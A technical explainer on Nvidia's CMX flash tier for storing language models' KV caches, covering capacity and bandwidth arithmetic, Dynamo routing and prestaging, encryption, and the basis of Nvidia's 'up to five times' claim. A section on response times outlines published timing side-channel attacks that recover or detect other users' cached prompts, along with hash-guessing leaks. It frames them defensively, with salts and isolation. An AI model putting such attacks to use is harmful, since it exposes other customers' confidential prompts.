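Nvidia connects the servers and enclosures with Spectrum-X, its version of Ethernet for AI systems. The machines exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without using the other machine's CPU. RDMA slows down badly when a network loses packets, and ordinary Ethernet switches discard packets when their queues are full. Spectrum-X slows senders before the queues fill and routes traffic around busy links. Avoiding delays matters when a cache arrives in thousands of blocks, because the model may have to wait for the slowest one.

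Accounts differ on which of a cluster's two networks carries this traffic. The east–west network connects GPUs in different racks. The north–south network connects the cluster to everything else, including users and the company's stored data. In Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), a transcript of the launch keynote, Huang says reaching company storage over the north–south network is too slow when many AIs do it at once, and he places the new tier on the east–west network. But Lockwood places the enclosures on the north–south network.

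The announced speeds support Lockwood's account. Tom's Hardware reports that each GPU gets 1.6 Tb/s through the ConnectX-9 cards that link racks of GPUs. Huang said each GPU gets 200 Gb/s to the context store, an eighth as much, which matches four GPUs sharing one 800 Gb/s BlueField-4. In its June overview, Nvidia also assigns CMX traffic to the BlueField-4 in the GPU server.

Huang's description makes sense as a statement about distance. Lockwood explains that the enclosures connect to the network before its "taper", where links to the rest of the data centre have less bandwidth than those inside the pod. Context can therefore travel between an enclosure and a GPU server without competing for bandwidth on those links. Huang also said the store was "right in the rack", but Nvidia's later pod design puts STX storage in a separate type of rack.

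### How much a pod holds

Huang gave three figures for capacity: four BlueFields in each enclosure, 150 TB of flash behind each BlueField, and 16 TB of flash for each GPU. Nvidia's pod has 1,152 GPUs, so the total is

1,152 GPUs × 16 TB = 18,432 TB

This could hold about 429,000 contexts of 131,072 tokens for the 80-layer model. All the pod's HBM could hold about 7,700, even if it held nothing else.

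It is not certain whether Huang meant 16 TB per GPU or per die. He said a rack had 144 Rubin GPUs, but Nvidia's published figure is 72. Each Rubin GPU has two pieces of silicon, called dies, so 144 is the number of dies. If he meant 16 TB per die, the total would be twice as large.

Two of his other figures suggest that he meant whole GPUs. He said each GPU already had about one terabyte inside the server, which matches the 1.04 TB total of a Rubin GPU's 288 GB of HBM and its 750 GB half share of a Vera CPU's maximum memory. The data rate of 200 Gb/s also fits four whole GPUs sharing a BlueField.

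The number of enclosures depends on how much flash each one holds. By Huang's figures, an enclosure has 4 × 150 = 600 TB, and a pod needs

18,432 ÷ 600 = 30.7, or 31 enclosures

Lockwood starts from the same total but gets 36 enclosures, assuming AIC's enclosure with 32 drives of 15.36 TB each. His answer is right if each drive is rounded up to 16 TB, which gives 512 TB per enclosure and 18,432 ÷ 512 = 36. With the exact drive size, the answer would be 38.

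AIC's product matches Huang's description less closely than Lockwood suggests. The number of BlueFields is the same, but 32 drives would need to hold 18.75 TB each to reach 600 TB, and AIC lists drives of 15, 30, 60, 122 and 256 TB.

Sixteen terabytes per GPU is generous. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, keeping paused caches for an hour took about five times the space of the active ones. If active caches filled a GPU's HBM, the paused ones would need about 1.5 TB, less than a tenth of Nvidia's planned flash. An operator could use the rest to keep caches for a day or more, but in the same calculation, keeping them for an hour already meant that 98.6% of the input was in the cache, which leaves little room for improvement. Other services may need more space because they have longer pauses or larger contexts. An operator also needs enough drives and enclosures to provide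 the required speed, even if it doesn't need all their capacity.

### How fast it could be

The speeds below are calculated from announced figures, and a real system would be slower. BlueField-4 has a network speed of 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s. Four GPUs share the BlueField in their server, so each can receive at most 25 GB/s.

The enclosures cannot supply that much to every GPU at once. With 31 enclosures of four BlueFields each, the limit is

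31 × 4 × 100 GB/s ÷ 1,152 GPUs = 10.8 GB/s per GPU

With Lockwood's 36 enclosures, each GPU gets 12.5 GB/s when all of them read at once. The pod's servers have 288 BlueFields and the enclosures have only 124 to 144, so at most about half the GPUs can read at full speed at once. A 43 GB cache would take 1.7 seconds to arrive when the tier is lightly loaded, and 3.4 to 4 seconds when every GPU is reading.

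The drives should be fast enough to use the full bandwidth of four BlueFields, at least for reading. That requires 12.5 GB/s from each of the 32 drives. ServeTheHome thinks AIC probably connects each drive through two lanes of PCIe Gen6, the latest standard link between drives and processors. Two lanes carry roughly 16 GB/s.

HBM is far faster than any of this. Nvidia's November figure for a Rubin GPU's HBM bandwidth is 19.2 TB/s, down from the 22 TB/s that Tom's Hardware reported in March. Even the lower figure is about 1,500 times CMX's 12.5 GB/s. If the GPU read a 43 GB cache from CMX for every token, it would produce one token every 3.4 seconds. CMX therefore can't replace HBM for active work. It adds room for paused work, whose cache has to return to GPU memory before the model can continue at a useful speed.

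Across a pod, 31 to 36 enclosures could read out about 300 caches of this size per second. Reading a full tier once would take 21 to 25 minutes, so if it were full of paused sessions, each could resume about once in that time on average. This would suit agents that wait for people better than agents that wait a few seconds for a tool.

The change to STX servers may not have made the enclosures slower, even though it halved the number of BlueFields in each. Tom's Hardware counts eight ConnectX-9 cards for four GPUs, with 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, or 800 Gb/s per card. An STX server has four of these cards, so its network limit is 400 GB/s, the same as for an enclosure with four Grace-based BlueFields. The server can reach that limit only if its processors and 24 drives can keep all four cards busy.

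Drive size has a much larger effect, because larger drives provide the same capacity with fewer enclosures and therefore fewer network ports. The table compares several ways to reach 18,432 TB, with each enclosure delivering 400 GB/s.

| Enclosure | Flash in each | Enclosures per pod | Speed per GPU if all read at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's figures | 600 TB | 31 | 10.8 GB/s |
| Lockwood's count | 512 TB | 36 | 12.5 GB/s |
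| STX server, 15.36 TB drives | 369 TB | 50 | 17.4 GB/s |
| STX server, 30.72 TB drives | 737 TB | 25 | 8.7 GB/s |
| AIC enclosure, 256 TB drives | 8,192 TB | 3 | 1.0 GB/s |

Capacity alone is not enough to compare CMX systems, because systems that hold the same amount of context can deliver it at different speeds. Three AIC enclosures with the largest drives would hold as much as 36 with small ones, but a 43 GB cache could take 41 seconds to arrive from the three when every GPU is reading.

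Nvidia has not said which drives it expects operators to use. Its June overview and its CMX product page describe the components but give no capacity or bandwidth for a pod, so estimates still depend on the figures Huang gave on stage in January.

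## How does stored context get back to the GPU in time, and how is it protected?

CMX's drives and network can return a long cache within seconds, but software first has to work out which cache an agent needs, where it is and when to start moving it. Nvidia's Dynamo software does most of this work. The law firm's agent illustrates the steps, assuming it runs on the 80-layer model.

### From prefill to flash

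During prefill, the model computes keys and values for the contract file. The inference engine, the program that runs the model on the GPU, stores them in fixed-size blocks of, for example, 16 or 64 tokens. For this model, a 16-token block takes 5.2 MB. When the agent pauses for the lawyer's approval, its 100,200 tokens fill 6,262 blocks, with eight tokens left over.

Dynamo's block manager, KVBM, tracks each block. Nvidia's *KVBM Design* describes four states: reset (empty), partial (filling up), complete (full) and registered (available to other requests). A registered block never changes. The eight leftover tokens are in a partial block, so the model will probably have to process them again later.

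To register a block, the manager gives it an identifier called a hash, a number computed from its content. Since keys and values also depend on the text before the block, the hash has to cover that text too. In simplified form:

h(i) = hash( h(i − 1), tokens in block i )

The first hash, h(0), can include an extra string called a salt, which matters for privacy. Two requests that begin with the same text and the same salt get the same hashes until their text diverges, so the manager can keep one copy of the blocks they share.

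According to *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026), Dynamo copies each finished block from the GPU's HBM to CPU memory and on to storage without waiting for HBM to fill up. Evicting the block from HBM later only frees the space, because a copy already exists elsewhere.

The drawback is that storage also receives blocks that no request will use again. Dhanani and Kosec, who work on Dynamo, estimate that about 40% of the tokens a reasoning model generates are intermediate thinking, whose cache is nearly worthless once the thinking ends. They are exploring ways to mark such blocks so that Dynamo doesn't write them to shared storage. Avoiding those writes could help a flash tier significantly, since the one in Li and colleagues' simulation wrote more data than it read.

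A block on its way to CMX passes through several layers of software and hardware:

- The block manager hands the block to NIXL, the Nvidia Inference Transfer Library. Nvidia built NIXL as a single interface to many kinds of memory and storage, each with its own plug-in.
- DOCA Memos, Nvidia's software kit for CMX, stores the block under a key and can fetch it again by that key. Nvidia designed it to manage sharing between the GPU servers and the storage machines.
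- The BlueField-4 in the GPU server sends the block across the network using NVMe over Fabrics, an extension of the standard protocol for flash drives.
- The BlueField-4 in the flash enclosure receives the block and writes it to a drive.

It is not entirely clear how these layers fit together. Lockwood infers that the block manager sits on top of NIXL and NIXL on top of the DOCA software, but he calls this a guess. Nvidia's block manager documentation lists levels G1 to G4 but no G3.5. The storage company MinIO warns in *Dynamo + MemKV*, a guide to connecting its own cache product, that the standard version of Dynamo has no extension point for adding another remote store. MinIO's customers therefore need a modified version, and a CMX partner with its own software could face the same problem.

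### Sending the request to its cache

When the lawyer approves the search and the results arrive, the agent program sends the model the full text, now 102,200 tokens. The program doesn't send the cache and has no record of which server holds it, so Dynamo has to choose a worker (one running copy of the model, on one or more GPUs) and get the cache to that worker.

Nvidia says its Grove tool places workloads across racks based partly on where their caches are, so that the workloads can keep reusing context when they move between servers. Grove determines where the copies of a model run, and Dynamo's router then picks one of those copies for each request. Because CMX shares context within a pod, copies that serve the same users should be in the same pod.

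According to Nvidia's *Router Design*, the router finds a cache by splitting the incoming text into blocks, hashing them, and looking them up in an index of which worker has which blocks. The index is a tree in which texts that begin alike share a branch until they diverge. Workers keep it up to date by reporting every block they store or remove. Dhanani and Kosec note that with N workers and no such index, an agent's next request would reach the same worker only about once in N times.

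The worker with the most cached text is not always the best choice, because it may be busy. The router therefore gives each worker a cost and picks the lowest. With default settings, the formula comes to:

cost = (blocks to prefill − credit for cached blocks) + blocks in use for decode

In Nvidia's example, a request needs up to 10 blocks of prefill, and the router compares three workers by adding the blocks each still has to prefill to its decode load. The first worker has two of the blocks cached in GPU memory and a decode load of 10, for a total of 18. The second has five cached blocks and a decode load of 5, for a total of 10. The third has eight cached blocks and a decode load of 9, for a total of 11. The router picks the second because its total is the lowest, even though the third has more of the request cached.

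A block in the worker's GPU memory gets full credit. Nvidia's *Configuration and Tuning* gives lower defaults for blocks further away: 0.75 for CPU memory, 0.5 for a shared cache and 0.25 for a local disk. Oddly, a block in a shared cache gets more credit than one on a disk in the same server, but operators can change these values, and Nvidia does not present them as CMX settings.

Suppose one server still has the law firm's 6,262 blocks in its CPU memory, and the others can reach them only through a shared cache. The request is about 6,388 blocks long. If the router counts each cached block once, the prefill part of the cost is about 1,691 on the first server and 3,257 on any other. The router chooses another server only if the first has at least 1,566 more blocks of work in progress than that server, or about 25,000 tokens. It therefore favors the server with the nearest copy, but the shared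 cache makes other servers reasonable alternatives when that one is busy.

An operator can also tie a session to one worker. This option is off by default in Dynamo, and Nvidia's example drops the tie after 300 idle seconds, half as long as the lawyer took. Losing the tie matters less with a shared storage tier, because any server in the pod can load the cache.

Subagents also benefit from shared storage. Dhanani and Kosec describe a lead agent that starts four subagents with the same tool definitions. If the subagents run on different workers without shared storage, each worker has to process those definitions separately. With shared storage, one worker processes them and the others load the result.

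However, the router can only direct requests to a stored copy after a worker has reported it. In Nvidia's example, 64 requests (16 problems with four attempts each) start with the same system prompt. If they all arrive at once, no worker has reported the prompt's blocks yet, so the router spreads the requests out and every worker computes the prompt. An optional setting makes the router keep a record of its recent decisions for a few seconds, so that it sends later requests to the same worker as the first.

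Shared storage also helps services that run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. The prefill GPU passes its cache to the decode GPU, which adds the answer's keys and values. On the next turn, a prefill GPU needs the whole cache, but only the decode GPU has the answer's part. If the decode GPU writes its new blocks to shared storage, any prefill GPU can fetch them.

### Prestaging

Nvidia attributes much of CMX's speed to prestaging (copying stored cache back towards the GPU before it is needed). In January the company wrote that block managers bring context into CPU or GPU memory "ahead of the decode phase".

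Loading could start when the request arrives. The cache would then be in place before decode, as Nvidia promises, but the user would wait for the transfer. The law firm's 33 GB cache would take about 1.3 seconds to load at the 25 GB/s available to one GPU on a lightly loaded tier, or about three seconds when every GPU is reading. That wait replaces most of the prefill pause. The model could start on its first layer while the cache for later layers is still arriving, which would shorten the wait. Nvidia's block manager should make this possible because it can time transfers by the model's progress through its layers.

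Alternatively, software could predict a request and load its cache before the request arrives. Dhanani and Kosec call this the "missing piece" for agents. In March 2026 they wrote that stored blocks reached the GPU only after the request had reached the worker, and that they were building hooks to let an agent program ask for blocks in advance. They have since updated the post but still describe the hooks as work in progress. Dynamo already accepts a related hint that lets an agent program ask a likely worker to start caching a request's text before the full request is ready.

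Prediction is feasible for the law firm's agent when the lawyer clicks "approve", because the click starts the search. If the search takes five seconds, the cache can return to the GPU in that time. If the lawyer types a new question instead, the question may be the first sign that the agent is about to resume. Very short tool calls leave too little time even with a perfect prediction. The median call in Zhu and colleagues' data took 0.3 seconds, in which a 25 GB/s link carries 7.5 GB, less than a quarter of this cache.

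Loading too early is also wasteful, because this cache would sit unused in more than a fifth of the 148 GB that the model leaves free on a Rubin GPU. CPU memory is a sensible halfway point, because the cache can be held there without taking HBM from active users.

### Missing and late blocks

When a block isn't where vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, needs it, the scheduler (the part that decides what the GPU works on next) first checks CPU memory and then each storage tier in a set order. A tier can return "hit", "miss" or "retry", according to Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues in *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM*.

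After a miss, the scheduler tries the next tier, and if no tier has the block, the model recomputes it. "Retry" means the answer or the data isn't ready yet, so the scheduler checks again in its next cycle. Parts of one request can come from different places, such as a local file and another server's memory.

Nvidia's design documents for the block manager and router do not give a time limit after which Dynamo stops waiting for a stored block and starts prefill. Such a limit would matter on a crowded network, because the GPU should recompute the text once that would be faster than finishing the transfer.

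How much the model has to reprocess also depends on which block is missing, because engines usually match cached text from the beginning and stop at the first gap. If the last of the law firm's 6,262 blocks is missing, the model has to reprocess 16 tokens, but if the first is missing, it has to reprocess everything, even though the other 6,261 blocks are still valid. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference engine, reduces this risk by evicting blocks from the end. Nvidia's *KV Cache System* explains that the engine removes a block only when no later cached block depends on it.

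### Three routes from flash to GPU

In older storage systems, data is copied from the drive to a storage controller, then to a file server, then to the GPU server's CPU memory, and finally to GPU memory (Prickett, 2026, *More Inference, Less Infrastructure*). RDMA can remove some of these steps. Nvidia, VAST Data and the vLLM developers differ on how many of the remaining steps are worth removing.

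Nvidia wants to move and protect stored context without using the GPU server's main CPU. The BlueField-4s at both ends of the transfer handle the network and storage protocols, encrypt the data and check it for errors. Nvidia argues that this reduces copying through the CPU's memory and leaves the CPU free for other tasks. With agents, those tasks often include running their tools.

Data that bypasses the CPU can still pass through the CPU's memory, because RDMA can write to that memory directly. In Nvidia's block manager, outgoing blocks go through CPU memory to storage. Returning blocks can take the same route back or go straight from disk to the GPU.

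VAST Data, which employs both Prickett and Lockwood, puts more of the system on the BlueField. Its storage software runs on the BlueField-4 in every GPU server, deciding where to place data, checking access and finding stored blocks. Each GPU server in effect has its own storage server that can reach every drive in the pool. Prickett says this eliminates a layer of x86 servers and lets data move between GPU memory and flash without an intermediate copy.

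Lockwood notes that Nvidia describes DOCA as the way for programs to reach CMX, whereas VAST's software presents the stored data as files through a standard called virtio-fs. VAST also lets customers switch on the data protection that Nvidia left out of CMX.

The vLLM developers chose the opposite approach and send everything through CPU memory. Ozeri and colleagues give four reasons:

- GPU memory is free again as soon as the copy to CPU memory finishes, without waiting for a slower write to storage. On the way back, vLLM reserves GPU memory only once the data has reached the CPU.
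- When a model runs on eight GPUs, each holds a slice of every block. vLLM combines the slices in CPU memory, so storage handles a few large transfers instead of many small ones.
- vLLM stores the combined data in one standard layout. A server that splits the model over two GPUs can then use the cache of one that splits it over four.
- Storage software becomes simple to write. It needs four basic functions, uses ordinary file or network libraries, and never has to deal with the GPU.

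The layout problem exists on a direct route too. In Dynamo, workers first exchange descriptions of their memory layouts, because a mismatch could corrupt the cache. vLLM's standard layout makes this exchange unnecessary but requires rearranging the data in CPU memory.

| | Nvidia | VAST Data | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the storage logic runs | BlueField-4s in the GPU server and the enclosure | mainly on the BlueField-4 in the GPU server | the GPU server's CPU |
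| Route back to the GPU | through CPU memory or direct | direct | always through CPU memory |
| How programs reach the data | by key, through DOCA Memos | as files | through file, object or peer-to-peer plug-ins |
| Special hardware | BlueField-4 | BlueField-4 | none |

The extra stop in CPU memory seems to add little overhead on Rubin. Nvidia lists the Vera CPU's memory bandwidth as up to 1.2 TB/s. Each CPU serves two GPUs, which can each receive 25 GB/s from CMX. Every byte is written to CPU memory and then read back, so the stop uses up to 100 GB/s, about 8% of that bandwidth. The added delay should also be small if early blocks move on to the GPU while later ones are still arriving, because the network remains the slowest part. A shortage of CPU memory is a better reason to avoid the stop than bandwidth or delay.

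One drawback of a direct transfer is that it has to reserve GPU memory before the data arrives. For the law firm's agent, that means holding 33 GB for one to three seconds. Direct transfers also have stricter hardware requirements. MinIO's *vLLM direct KV offloading + MemKV* describes a plug-in that gives vLLM a direct route to GPU memory. The plug-in needs a network card that can access that memory, and the worker stops at startup if the plug-in can't reach one.

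When software has prestaged the cache in time, the choice of route probably makes little difference to the user. It matters more when a request arrives without warning, because the user then waits for every step. Ozeri and colleagues report large gains from storage in their own test even though the data stopped in CPU memory on the way, so a flash tier can be useful without bypassing CPU memory.

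### Encryption, integrity and lost blocks

A stored cache is derived from users' documents and conversations, so it needs protection even though it isn't readable text. BlueField-4's circuits for encryption and checksums work at up to 800 Gb/s, its full network speed, so encryption shouldn't slow transfers down. Encryption also makes data from a stolen drive or intercepted traffic useless without the key. On its product page and in its June overview, Nvidia doesn't specify where CMX keeps the keys or whether each customer has a separate one.

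The checksums are cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs), which detect accidental changes. If a few bits of a block flip on a drive, the model could still use the block and produce a slightly wrong answer without any error message. With a checksum, the system can reject the block and have the model recompute it. A CRC does not protect against deliberate tampering, because an attacker who can change the data can also compute a matching CRC.

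Lockwood points out that a KV cache's contents never change, so it doesn't need the locks and careful updates that storage systems normally use to prevent reads of outdated copies. Software only needs to write each block once and read it many times, and he expects detecting failures to be the hardest part.

The engine can recompute a lost block, so no data is permanently lost, but recomputing could take considerable time. Suppose a pod has 36 enclosures with 32 drives each, and the software spreads blocks randomly over all 1,152 drives. The law firm's cache would then have five or six blocks on each drive. If one drive failed, nearly every cache of this length would lose some blocks, and the first gap would come on average about a sixth of the way through the text. An engine that stops at the first gap would have to recompute everything after it.

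Keeping each cache on a few drives would limit the number of agents affected when a drive fails, but those drives might deliver the cache too slowly. Software that recomputes only the missing blocks would avoid most of the damage. Nvidia has not described how CMX spreads blocks over drives. Prickett writes that losing a server in VAST's design does not force the whole system to rebuild its context, even when customers turn off data protection.

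### Keeping customers apart

The BlueField-4 that controls access to the context tier is a separate computer, so it can keep enforcing its rules even if an attacker takes over the GPU server's operating system. Nvidia does not explain in its June overview how it separates one customer's blocks from another's.

The security software that Nvidia announced for STX in May answers only part of this question. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX*, DOCA Flow helps isolate network traffic between customers, DOCA Argus monitors what agents do, and DOCA Vault checks which programs may open which files. Lockwood notes in *Vera BlueField-4 STX* that Vault works only with file traffic. It could work with VAST's file-based version of CMX, but apparently not with blocks that programs fetch by key through DOCA Memos.

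### What response times can reveal

Even perfect encryption would not stop a shared cache from leaking information through response times. Answers start sooner when the text of the prompt is already cached, and a user can measure the difference. If a prompt that the user has never sent before gets an unusually fast reply, someone else has probably sent the same text recently.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), an early study of this problem, describes a search that recovers another user's prompt one token at a time. *Mirage* (2026) sets out the basic step. An attacker who knows how a prompt begins sends that beginning followed by a guess at the next word or phrase. If the guess is right, the server can reuse more of its cache and the answer starts slightly sooner. The attacker then keeps the guess and moves on to the next part.

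An attacker can work through an ordinary API without inside access, as did several studies cited in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025). But the timing signal is not always strong enough. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the signal's strength depends on the length of the shared text, model size, system load and hardware.

Reusing only whole blocks should make guessing harder, because with 16-token blocks an attacker gets no signal until all 16 tokens are right. But TensorRT-LLM also reuses partly matching blocks by default, which lets an attacker guess fewer tokens at a time. An attacker may also already know most of a block, such as a standard contract clause where only the name or amount is unknown.

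An attacker can more easily test whether a whole document is in the cache than reconstruct an unknown one. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes a published attack called PROMPTPEEK, in which the attacker times a list of plausible prompts to see which ones are cached. In the paper's simulation, a cached prompt took 5 milliseconds and an uncached one took 50. Similarly, a rival with a copy of the law firm's contract could learn whether another customer of the service was working on it. The rival would need to use the same agent program so that the text before the contract matched. For a file of 100,000 tokens, the time difference could be several seconds, too long for ordinary network delay to hide.

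A tier like CMX could make these attacks easier because it keeps caches longer, which gives the attacker more time, and shares them across a pod, so the attacker's request doesn't have to reach the same server as the victim's. The delay could also reveal roughly how recently someone used the text, since reading the law firm's cache takes about 2 milliseconds from HBM and more than a second from CMX.

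Long storage also makes it harder for the attacker to repeat a measurement. The server caches each guess, so a second try with the same text will be fast whether or not the victim ever sent it. The attacker has to wait for the server to evict the guess before measuring again, which is feasible on a small cache but could take hours on a large flash tier.

The simplest defence is not to share caches between customers. In TensorRT-LLM, a request can include a value called cache_salt, which limits block reuse to requests with the same value. Nvidia recommends this to guard against prompt theft, but the salt is optional and reuse across requests is on by default. At least one hosted service works the same way. Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching* warns that requests with identical beginnings may share a cache unless the customer sets a salt.

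A salt works only if an attacker can't copy it. Nvidia suggests a user or customer ID as one option, but if callers can choose their own salt, an attacker could enter someone else's ID. It would be safer for the service to set the salt or to use a secret string.

Giving each customer a separate cache need not reduce reuse much. In Wang and colleagues' data, most reuse came from earlier turns of the same session, which a per-customer salt does not affect, and only about a fifth came from system prompts. Each customer would need to compute a system prompt only once before reusing it. Agents should therefore lose well under a fifth of their reuse, though the loss could be larger for a service where many customers ask about the same long public document.

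Researchers have proposed finer-grained methods that keep some sharing. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing* would share only some cached text between users. *CacheSolidarity* argues for matching the defence to how exploitable the leak is in a given system, and *Mirage* proposes a form of isolation with a mathematical guarantee. For most agent services, a salt per customer seems good enough and is much simpler.

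Hashes can leak information even to someone who can't measure timing. Anyone who can read a block's hash and knows how the software computes it can guess the block's contents, hash the guess, and compare. Dynamo includes these hashes in its reports of stored and removed blocks, which storage companies can subscribe to. Nvidia has added an experimental option that uses a secret key for some of the router's hashes, but the lookup of cached blocks still uses public hashes. Nvidia advises operators to keep even the keyed hashes on a trusted internal network.

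Nvidia documents encryption, integrity checks and isolated access for CMX, but its January post, June overview and product page do not describe any defence against timing leaks or state whether customers share cached blocks by default. The salt in TensorRT-LLM would also protect CMX if it were part of the key DOCA Memos uses to store each block. Dynamo's block manager accepts a salt when it starts a new sequence, which suggests that this is possible. An operator with several customers on one CMX pool would need to confirm that the key includes the salt, particularly if a partner has replaced Nvidia's storage software with its own.

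## What does "up to five times" mean, and when could it be true?

Since January, Nvidia has promised up to five times as many tokens per second, but its press releases, technical post and product overview don't describe the test behind the figure. Arithmetic shows that for a typical coding agent to see a fivefold gain, the system that CMX replaces would have to recompute the agent's whole history on more than half of all model calls.

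### Nvidia's claims side by side

| Announcement | Tokens per second | Power or energy efficiency | Nvidia's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, ICMS | up to 5x | up to 5x | "traditional storage" |
| March, CMX | up to 5x | no figure | "traditional storage" |
| March, STX | up to 5x | up to 4x | for energy, "traditional CPU architectures for high-performance storage" |
| June, CMX | up to 5x | up to 5x | "traditional storage-based approaches" |

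In the March press release, Nvidia also claimed that STX can ingest twice as many pages of company data per second. That claim is about preparing documents for AI use and is unrelated to the KV cache.

"Up to" makes the figure a maximum, and a single favourable test would be enough to justify it. In one sentence of its January technical post, Nvidia omits the qualifier and writes that the new storage "enables 5x higher tokens‑per‑second". Elsewhere it includes "up to" and limits the claim to long-context and agentic workloads.

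For the claims in the table, Nvidia doesn't give the model, the context length, the number of users, the cache hit rate or the hardware on both sides, all of which someone would need to repeat the test. VentureBeat noted after the March announcement that Nvidia had not specified the baseline, and advised buyers to establish it before relying on the numbers. Nvidia's later material doesn't supply these details either. Its July post on BlueField lists the benefits of CMX without numbers, and Elmeleegy describes the platform in November without a multiplier.

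Nvidia first made the "up to five times" claim months before BlueField-4 was due to ship, so the figure may have come from a projection or from early hardware.

The missing baseline matters because "traditional storage" covers very different systems. NAND Research's *Improving Inference with NVIDIA's 'CMX' Inference Context Memory Storage Platform* describes a slow one, which copies data several times before it reaches the GPU. Such systems are also designed for only some clients to read at any moment, whereas GPU servers read and write context continuously.

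Other storage is much faster. MinIO's *Benchmarks* reports 97.4 GB/s between one GPU server and two storage servers with 12 drives each, over two 400 Gb/s links. A BlueField-4 in a GPU server can transfer at most 100 GB/s, so although CMX could be five times as fast as the slow system, it could hardly deliver a cache to a single server faster than MinIO's setup does.

### How much GPU time would have to be wasted?

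Suppose a GPU spends a share s of its time recomputing old context or waiting for it. If a new storage tier removes all of that waste, the GPU can spend the time on useful work, and its throughput rises by this factor:

gain = 1 / (1 − s)

If 20% of GPU time is wasted, eliminating the waste raises throughput by a quarter. If 50% is wasted, eliminating it doubles throughput. A fivefold gain requires the wasted share, s, to be 80%, meaning the GPU previously did useful work only a fifth of the time.

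The gain falls quickly if some waste remains. If s is 80% and the tier removes nine tenths of it, throughput rises 3.6-fold. This is why NAND Research says the fivefold claim depends critically on prestaging, since a cache that arrives late removes only part of the wait. The operator also needs enough requests to fill the time saved. Otherwise users get faster answers, but the service doesn't produce more tokens.

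The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded offer a way to estimate s. Suppose the 80-layer model runs on one Rubin GPU, which serves three such sessions at a time and performs an effective 5 petaflops (5 × 10^15 operations per second). A typical call then takes this much GPU time:

- 0.96 seconds to generate 214 tokens, as the call's share of the time the GPU needs to read the model's weights and three caches for every token
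- 0.08 seconds to process 875 new tokens
- 7.0 seconds to recompute 119,000 old tokens, if their cache is gone

The useful work takes about one second. If the server had to recompute the history on every call, it would waste 87% of its time, and a perfect cache would raise throughput almost eightfold. It would waste exactly 80% of its time if it had to recompute the history on 59% of calls.

Servers that keep caches for even a few minutes recompute far less. In Zhu and colleagues' calculation, a server that evicts paused caches after five minutes recomputes about 5% of the old tokens. By the same arithmetic, eliminating that work would raise throughput by a factor of about 1.3. With eviction after one minute, the server recomputes about 13%, and the factor is 1.9.

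A fivefold gain is more plausible for the kind of overloaded server Tiwari and colleagues describe, which could spend most of its time rebuilding evicted caches. But an operator could also relieve such a server by adding CPU memory or pooling existing local drives, so not all of the gain would be specific to CMX.

### Is it faster to reload a cache or recompute it?

The calculation so far treats loading a cache as free. To see when loading is worthwhile at all, take a context of N tokens. Prefill from scratch requires roughly this many operations:

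2 × parameters × N + 2 × layers × width × N²

The first term is the number of operations needed to pass each token through the model's weights, and the second is the number needed for attention. The width is the number of query heads times the head dimension, or 64 × 128 = 8,192. For the 70-billion-parameter model and 131,072 tokens, the terms are 1.8 × 10^16 and 2.3 × 10^16, for a total of 4.1 × 10^16 operations.

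At an effective 5 petaflops, this takes 8.2 seconds. Reloading the 43 GB cache takes 3.4 seconds at 12.5 GB/s, the speed each GPU gets when every GPU in the pod reads at once from 36 enclosures. With reloading, the user therefore waits less than half as long.

However, 5 petaflops is an assumption. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, gives Rubin's peak as 50 petaflops with NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. Prefill runs below the peak, and wider number formats are slower, but well-tuned software might achieve more than 5 petaflops. At 20 petaflops, recomputing the same context would take 2.0 seconds, less than the 3.4 seconds needed to reload it.

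The table shows the link speed at which both options take the same time. Reloading is faster on any link that exceeds it.

| Context length | At 5 petaflops | At 10 petaflops | At 20 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 10.9 GB/s | 21.7 GB/s | 43.5 GB/s |
| 32,768 tokens | 9.0 GB/s | 17.9 GB/s | 35.8 GB/s |
| 131,072 tokens | 5.3 GB/s | 10.5 GB/s | 21.0 GB/s |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1.1 GB/s | 2.3 GB/s | 4.5 GB/s |

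When the storage tier is quiet, CMX can give each GPU up to 25 GB/s, which is enough to make reloading faster than recomputing for every entry except the two shortest contexts at 20 petaflops. At 12.5 GB/s, recomputing is faster for contexts shorter than about 93,000 tokens on a GPU running at 10 petaflops, and shorter than about 293,000 tokens at 20 petaflops. At 5 petaflops, reloading is faster at any length. Splitting the model over several GPUs changes little, because each GPU adds both computing power and its own share of the link.

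Reloading a cache can increase the operator's total throughput even when recomputing it would give the individual user a faster answer. Recomputing occupies the GPU's processors, but the GPU can work for other users while a cache arrives over the network.

### Could the network support a fivefold gain?

In the coding-agent example, a fivefold gain requires the link to carry a steady 22 GB/s per GPU, because each GPU must complete about one call per second and load a 39 GB cache for 59% of those calls.

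One GPU in a lightly used pod could get that much, but not every GPU at once. At 12.5 GB/s, the gain in this example can't exceed about 3.3-fold, however often the old system had to recompute. A pod would need about 64 enclosures, each delivering 400 GB/s, to support a fivefold gain on every GPU. Faster storage processors would speed up the enclosures, but each GPU would still be limited to 25 GB/s.

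The claim is easier to meet with longer contexts, because recomputation time grows faster than cache size. At 12.5 GB/s and 5 petaflops, reloading becomes five times as fast as recomputing at around 393,000 tokens. For a million tokens, reloading takes 26 seconds and recomputing takes 290. Nvidia's restriction to long-context workloads is therefore important, and the typical call in the coding data is well short of 393,000 tokens. Models with smaller caches would also need less bandwidth for the same gain.

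Comparing CMX with a system that waits for slow storage is an easier way to reach five. If the older storage delivers 2.5 GB/s to each GPU, the 43 GB cache takes 17 seconds to arrive, five times as long as from CMX. If the GPUs have no other work while they wait, throughput could differ by nearly the same factor. But the GPU could have recomputed the cache in 8.2 seconds. Compared with a system that recomputes whenever that is faster, CMX would be only 2.4 times as fast at restoring this context. Nvidia doesn't say whether its baseline system could make that choice.

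### What the power figure covers

In a table in its June overview, Nvidia limits the fivefold power claim to "KV cache operations", meaning the work of storing and moving the cache. Below the table, it applies the same figure to long-context and agentic inference in general, which a reader could take to include the GPUs.

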